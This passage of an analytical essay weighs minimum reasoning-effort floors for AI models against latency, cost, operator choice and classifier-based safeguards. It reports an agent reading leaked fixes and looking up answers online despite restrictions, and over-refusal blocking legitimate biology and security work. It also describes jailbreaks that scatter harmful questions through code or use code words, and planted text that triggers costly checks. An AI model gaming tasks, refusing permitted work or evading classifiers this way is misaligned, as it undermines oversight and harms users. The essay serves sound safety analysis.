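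A chat user may not mind waiting five seconds for the answer to a hard question, but the same wait is irritating for a menu translation. Voice assistants need to respond faster because people in conversation usually answer each other within a fraction of a second, and after five seconds of silence a caller may think the line has dropped. Autocomplete can tolerate almost no delay, because by the time the suggestion appears, the user has already typed the words it was meant to save. The latency objection succeeds for voice assistants and autocomplete, since a universal 500-token floor would effectively ban them.

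A triggered floor is easier to accommodate because it applies only to the few requests that the trigger flags. A voice assistant could tell the caller that it needs a moment on those requests. An autocomplete tool could withhold a flagged suggestion with very little inconvenience to the user.

Agents multiply the delay because they call the model repeatedly. Over 300 calls, a universal floor adds 25 minutes and $3.75. A floor triggered on 2 percent of calls adds 30 seconds on average, but some tasks will trigger it far more often than others. An agent that repairs security flaws might trigger it on nearly every call and take nearly the full 25 minutes longer.

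*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) prices waiting by multiplying the time a model spends generating tokens by the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. By that measure, five seconds cost 4.7 cents, nearly four times the price of the tokens. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's bill at xhigh effort averaged $1.24 per repair on a set of software repairs that it completed at every effort level. Including waiting time raised the average to $4.62, which implies a wait of about six minutes per repair.

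This method assumes the user sits idle throughout, which is often false for a long agent task. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that people do other things while an agent runs, but cite research showing that switching between tasks causes stress and impairs later work. Their estimate also leaves out time spent waiting in queues and running tools.

Customers can pay to reduce the delay. According to Finout (2026), a company that sells software for managing cloud costs, Opus 5's fast mode runs at 2.5 times the normal speed, and Anthropic charges double for it. The 500 tokens would then take 2 seconds instead of 5 and cost 2.5 cents.

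However, less reasoning does not always save time or money. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort on agent tasks that it solved at every setting. Each call sends the growing history of the task to the model again, so turning reasoning off made the tasks 4.58 times as expensive. A provider that removed the "none" setting would have saved these customers money.

### Whether more effort is worth buying

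Sun and colleagues published a study in October 2026 of what buyers get for higher effort. They tested Claude Sonnet 5, three sizes of GPT-5.6 and four open-weight models (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash). The tasks were 30 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. Each model ran the same tasks at different effort settings, with nothing else changed.

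Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but they also failed on some that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, this happened to all eight models between their lowest and highest levels. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh, it gained five tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per level, so chance could explain losses of this size. If a model has an 80 percent chance of solving a task at either level, it will solve it at the lower level and fail at the higher one 16 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.2). With 89 such tasks, that would mean about 14 losses. The researchers also analyzed a separate set of 113 software tasks with four runs per level and found losses at rates comparable to chance. Higher effort therefore doesn't seem to damage a model's ability on particular tasks, but a single run at higher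 effort can still fail where a run at lower effort succeeded.

The extra expense is more certain. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on the software repairs rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

Sun and colleagues recommend a method they call laddering, in which a model starts at the lowest effort level and retries at the highest only if a check shows that the first attempt failed. Laddering did at least as well as a single attempt at the highest level for every model and set of tasks. On Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0 to 88.6 percent and cut its cost by 17.4 percent. Part of the gain comes from the second attempt. On the 113 software tasks, two attempts at xhigh solved 79.9 percent at an average cost of $6.04, while laddering solved 76.8 percent at $3.80.

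For ordinary work, this is a good argument against using high effort by default. It does not apply to refusals, because laddering needs a reliable sign of failure. Broken code fails its tests, but when a model writes a convincing email for a scammer, the scammer is satisfied and nothing prompts a retry. A naive ladder could even increase the risk by treating a refusal as a failure and resending the harmful request at another level.

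Accuracy scores can also penalize safe behavior. Sun and colleagues counted refusals by the provider as wrong answers on the science questions. That is reasonable in a test of usefulness, but the score doesn't measure whether a refusal was right. The losses also fall on different people, since a buyer who chooses too little effort for a programming task gets a broken program, while the victim of a harmful answer had no part in the choice.

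One safety-relevant result counts against requiring high effort for agents. In the original SWE-Bench Pro setup, the project history contained the correct repair, and GPT-5.6 Sol read that repair on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at xhigh. After the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, the model still tried to look up answers online on 9.1 percent of tasks at low effort and 68.2 percent at xhigh. Looking up an answer is far less serious than helping an attacker, but an operator who wants an agent to stay within its assigned task can't assume that more reasoning will help.

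### Refusals that fall on professionals

Requests that look dangerous are routine in some jobs. A toxicologist asks about lethal doses, a security engineer about break-ins, and a defense lawyer about how a fraud worked. A triggered floor would apply to these requests more often than to others, so these professionals would wait longer for answers. If the extra reasoning made the model more cautious, they would also face more refusals. An average over all users would hide these effects. If they make up 1 percent of users and the model refuses a tenth of their requests, those refusals add only 0.1 percentage points to the average refusal rate.

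Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how large the burden can be. It launched in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent. The update mostly helped clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent in tests that its safeguards affected.

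Security work has a similar problem. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless to catch more of the harmful ones, and that a new classifier flagged routine coding and debugging more often. The classifiers are meant to block all penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its own systems, and they also block a large fraction of lower-risk security work. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but still more than for Opus 5.

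In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude to look for security weaknesses in the engineer's own product. Claude found one that could be fixed with one line, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objects that an exemption takes several business days and requires an identity document, while criminals can use models without safeguards.

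None of these blocks came from forced reasoning. A classifier that raises a false alarm blocks the request or sends it to a weaker model. Under a triggered floor, the same false alarm adds a few seconds, after which the model may well give a full answer. A false alarm therefore does less harm under the floor, as long as the reasoning doesn't produce many new refusals. If the reasoning made the model refuse an additional 10 percent of the harmless requests flagged in the earlier example, wrongful refusals would rise by 0.19 percent of all requests, compared with the 0.05 percent that Anthropic's newest screening system refuses.

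### Operators who know their own risks

Operators can also object that they know their products better than the provider does. A hospital that uses a model to sort appointment notes knows who writes the notes and who reads the output. It pays for the tokens and may answer to its own regulator. A provider that forces it to buy more reasoning is guessing about risks the hospital has already assessed.

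This objection is sound when an operator trusts every user and everything the model reads, since extra reasoning then prevents little misuse. It is weaker when the product has anonymous users or the model reads outside material, because the people a failure would hurt did not agree to the operator's choice.

An operator can also know its product well without knowing what the effort setting does. Sun and colleagues describe reasoning effort as a credence good, an economist's term for a service whose value the buyer can't judge even after receiving it. A driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair doesn't know whether a cheaper one would have been enough. Similarly, an operator whose product has had no incidents at low effort doesn't know whether the setting was safe or the operator was lucky. Published results for each level would remove some of that doubt and strengthen the case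 for operator choice.

### Running up someone else's bill

A rule that forces a model to reason also lets attackers waste other people's money. They could flood a shop's free chatbot with alarming requests, or plant alarming text on pages that agents read. Anthropic's classifiers review web results and files as well as the user's message, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Planted text could also trigger a reasoning floor that used the same kind of check.

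With a 500-token floor on Opus 5, 100,000 such requests would cost the victim an extra $1,250. But the attacker could do more damage even without the floor, for example by asking the chatbot for a 5,000-token essay, which costs 12.5 cents, ten times as much as the forced reasoning. Operators already need per-visitor usage limits, which would also contain this attack.

The form of the floor matters more. A minimum of 500 tokens can add at most 500 tokens to a request, while a rule that switches the request to high effort has no such limit. On the software repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's costs rose about 4.5-fold between low and xhigh effort. A provider that uses named levels for its floor should therefore cap the tokens the floor can add.

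Attackers who use their own paid accounts mostly hurt themselves. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model writes anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It limits these charges to biology, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and the development of advanced language models, where its false alarm rates are lowest. If it charged for every flagged request, it would also bill people like the engineer with the one-line fix.

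### Moving the protection into classifiers

The most serious alternative to requiring minimum deliberation is to set no minimum and rely on separate classifiers. Users could then choose any effort level, and the classifiers would run at full strength regardless.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) provides the best recent evidence for this approach. The Anthropic researchers built four systems to detect requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The oldest uses one classifier for the user's message and another that sees only the answer. Attackers got past it by scattering a harmful question through computer code, or by having the model disguise its answer with code words. The researchers then used one classifier that reads both sides of the conversation together, which made such tricks harder.

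Two changes cut the cost. First, a small classifier screened every exchange and sent only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Then a probe replaced the small classifier. The probe is a simple calculation on the internal state the model already produces as it writes, so it adds almost no compute. It sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier.

Paid testers tried to find jailbreaks for each system. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

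| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

The fall in cost is large, but the gain in security between the first and last rows is less certain. The last row's security figure is based on one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the first row's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but there would still be about a 12 percent chance of seeing one or none. The refusal figures come from a month when the newest system ran on real traffic without blocking anything. It would have refused 500 requests in a million, and some of those refusals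 may have been correct.

This design works well against the fragmented requests that low-effort models handle badly. It does much the same job as a second risk check on a finished draft, but the classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it earlier. Disguising a request can also leave the attacker with a less accurate answer. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguise methods to science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other.

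Other companies use similar systems. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, describes monitors on GPT-5.6 that read the model's internal state and pause only suspicious answers while a second check decides whether to continue. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe that passes a request to an expensive model only when the probe is uncertain. Past a certain point, passing on more requests increased the number of errors. Most of the combinations tested had overlapping margins of error, so the results don't establish which is best.

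The claim that such classifiers work equally well at every effort level is plausible but needs testing. A separate classifier has its own settings, which the user can't lower, but a probe reads the internal state of the model it protects, and that state may change when the model reasons less. In Anthropic's newest system, the probe's score alone determines the outcome for about 94.5 percent of traffic and makes up 55 percent of the final score for the rest. Cunningham and colleagues did not compare effort levels, but they could do so by replaying the same attacks at low and high effort and counting how many the probe misses at each.

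Coverage is a bigger limitation. The 0.05 percent refusal rate applies to weapons topics, where the forbidden material is fairly distinct. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests that harmful security work is harder to separate from legitimate work. Fraud and scams fall outside the scope of Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, though other classifiers cover some of these cases. Low reasoning effort also hinders an attacker least on writing tasks. A weapons classifier also would not flag a hiring assistant that picks unlawful interview questions.

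A provider with accurate classifiers for the most serious harms therefore has little reason to set a minimum reasoning effort for all users to prevent those harms. For the many lesser harms that no classifier covers well, the model's own refusals still matter, and the provider has to train and test them at low effort. Hosts of open-weight models have to add classifiers themselves. Some classifiers, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, also have effort settings.
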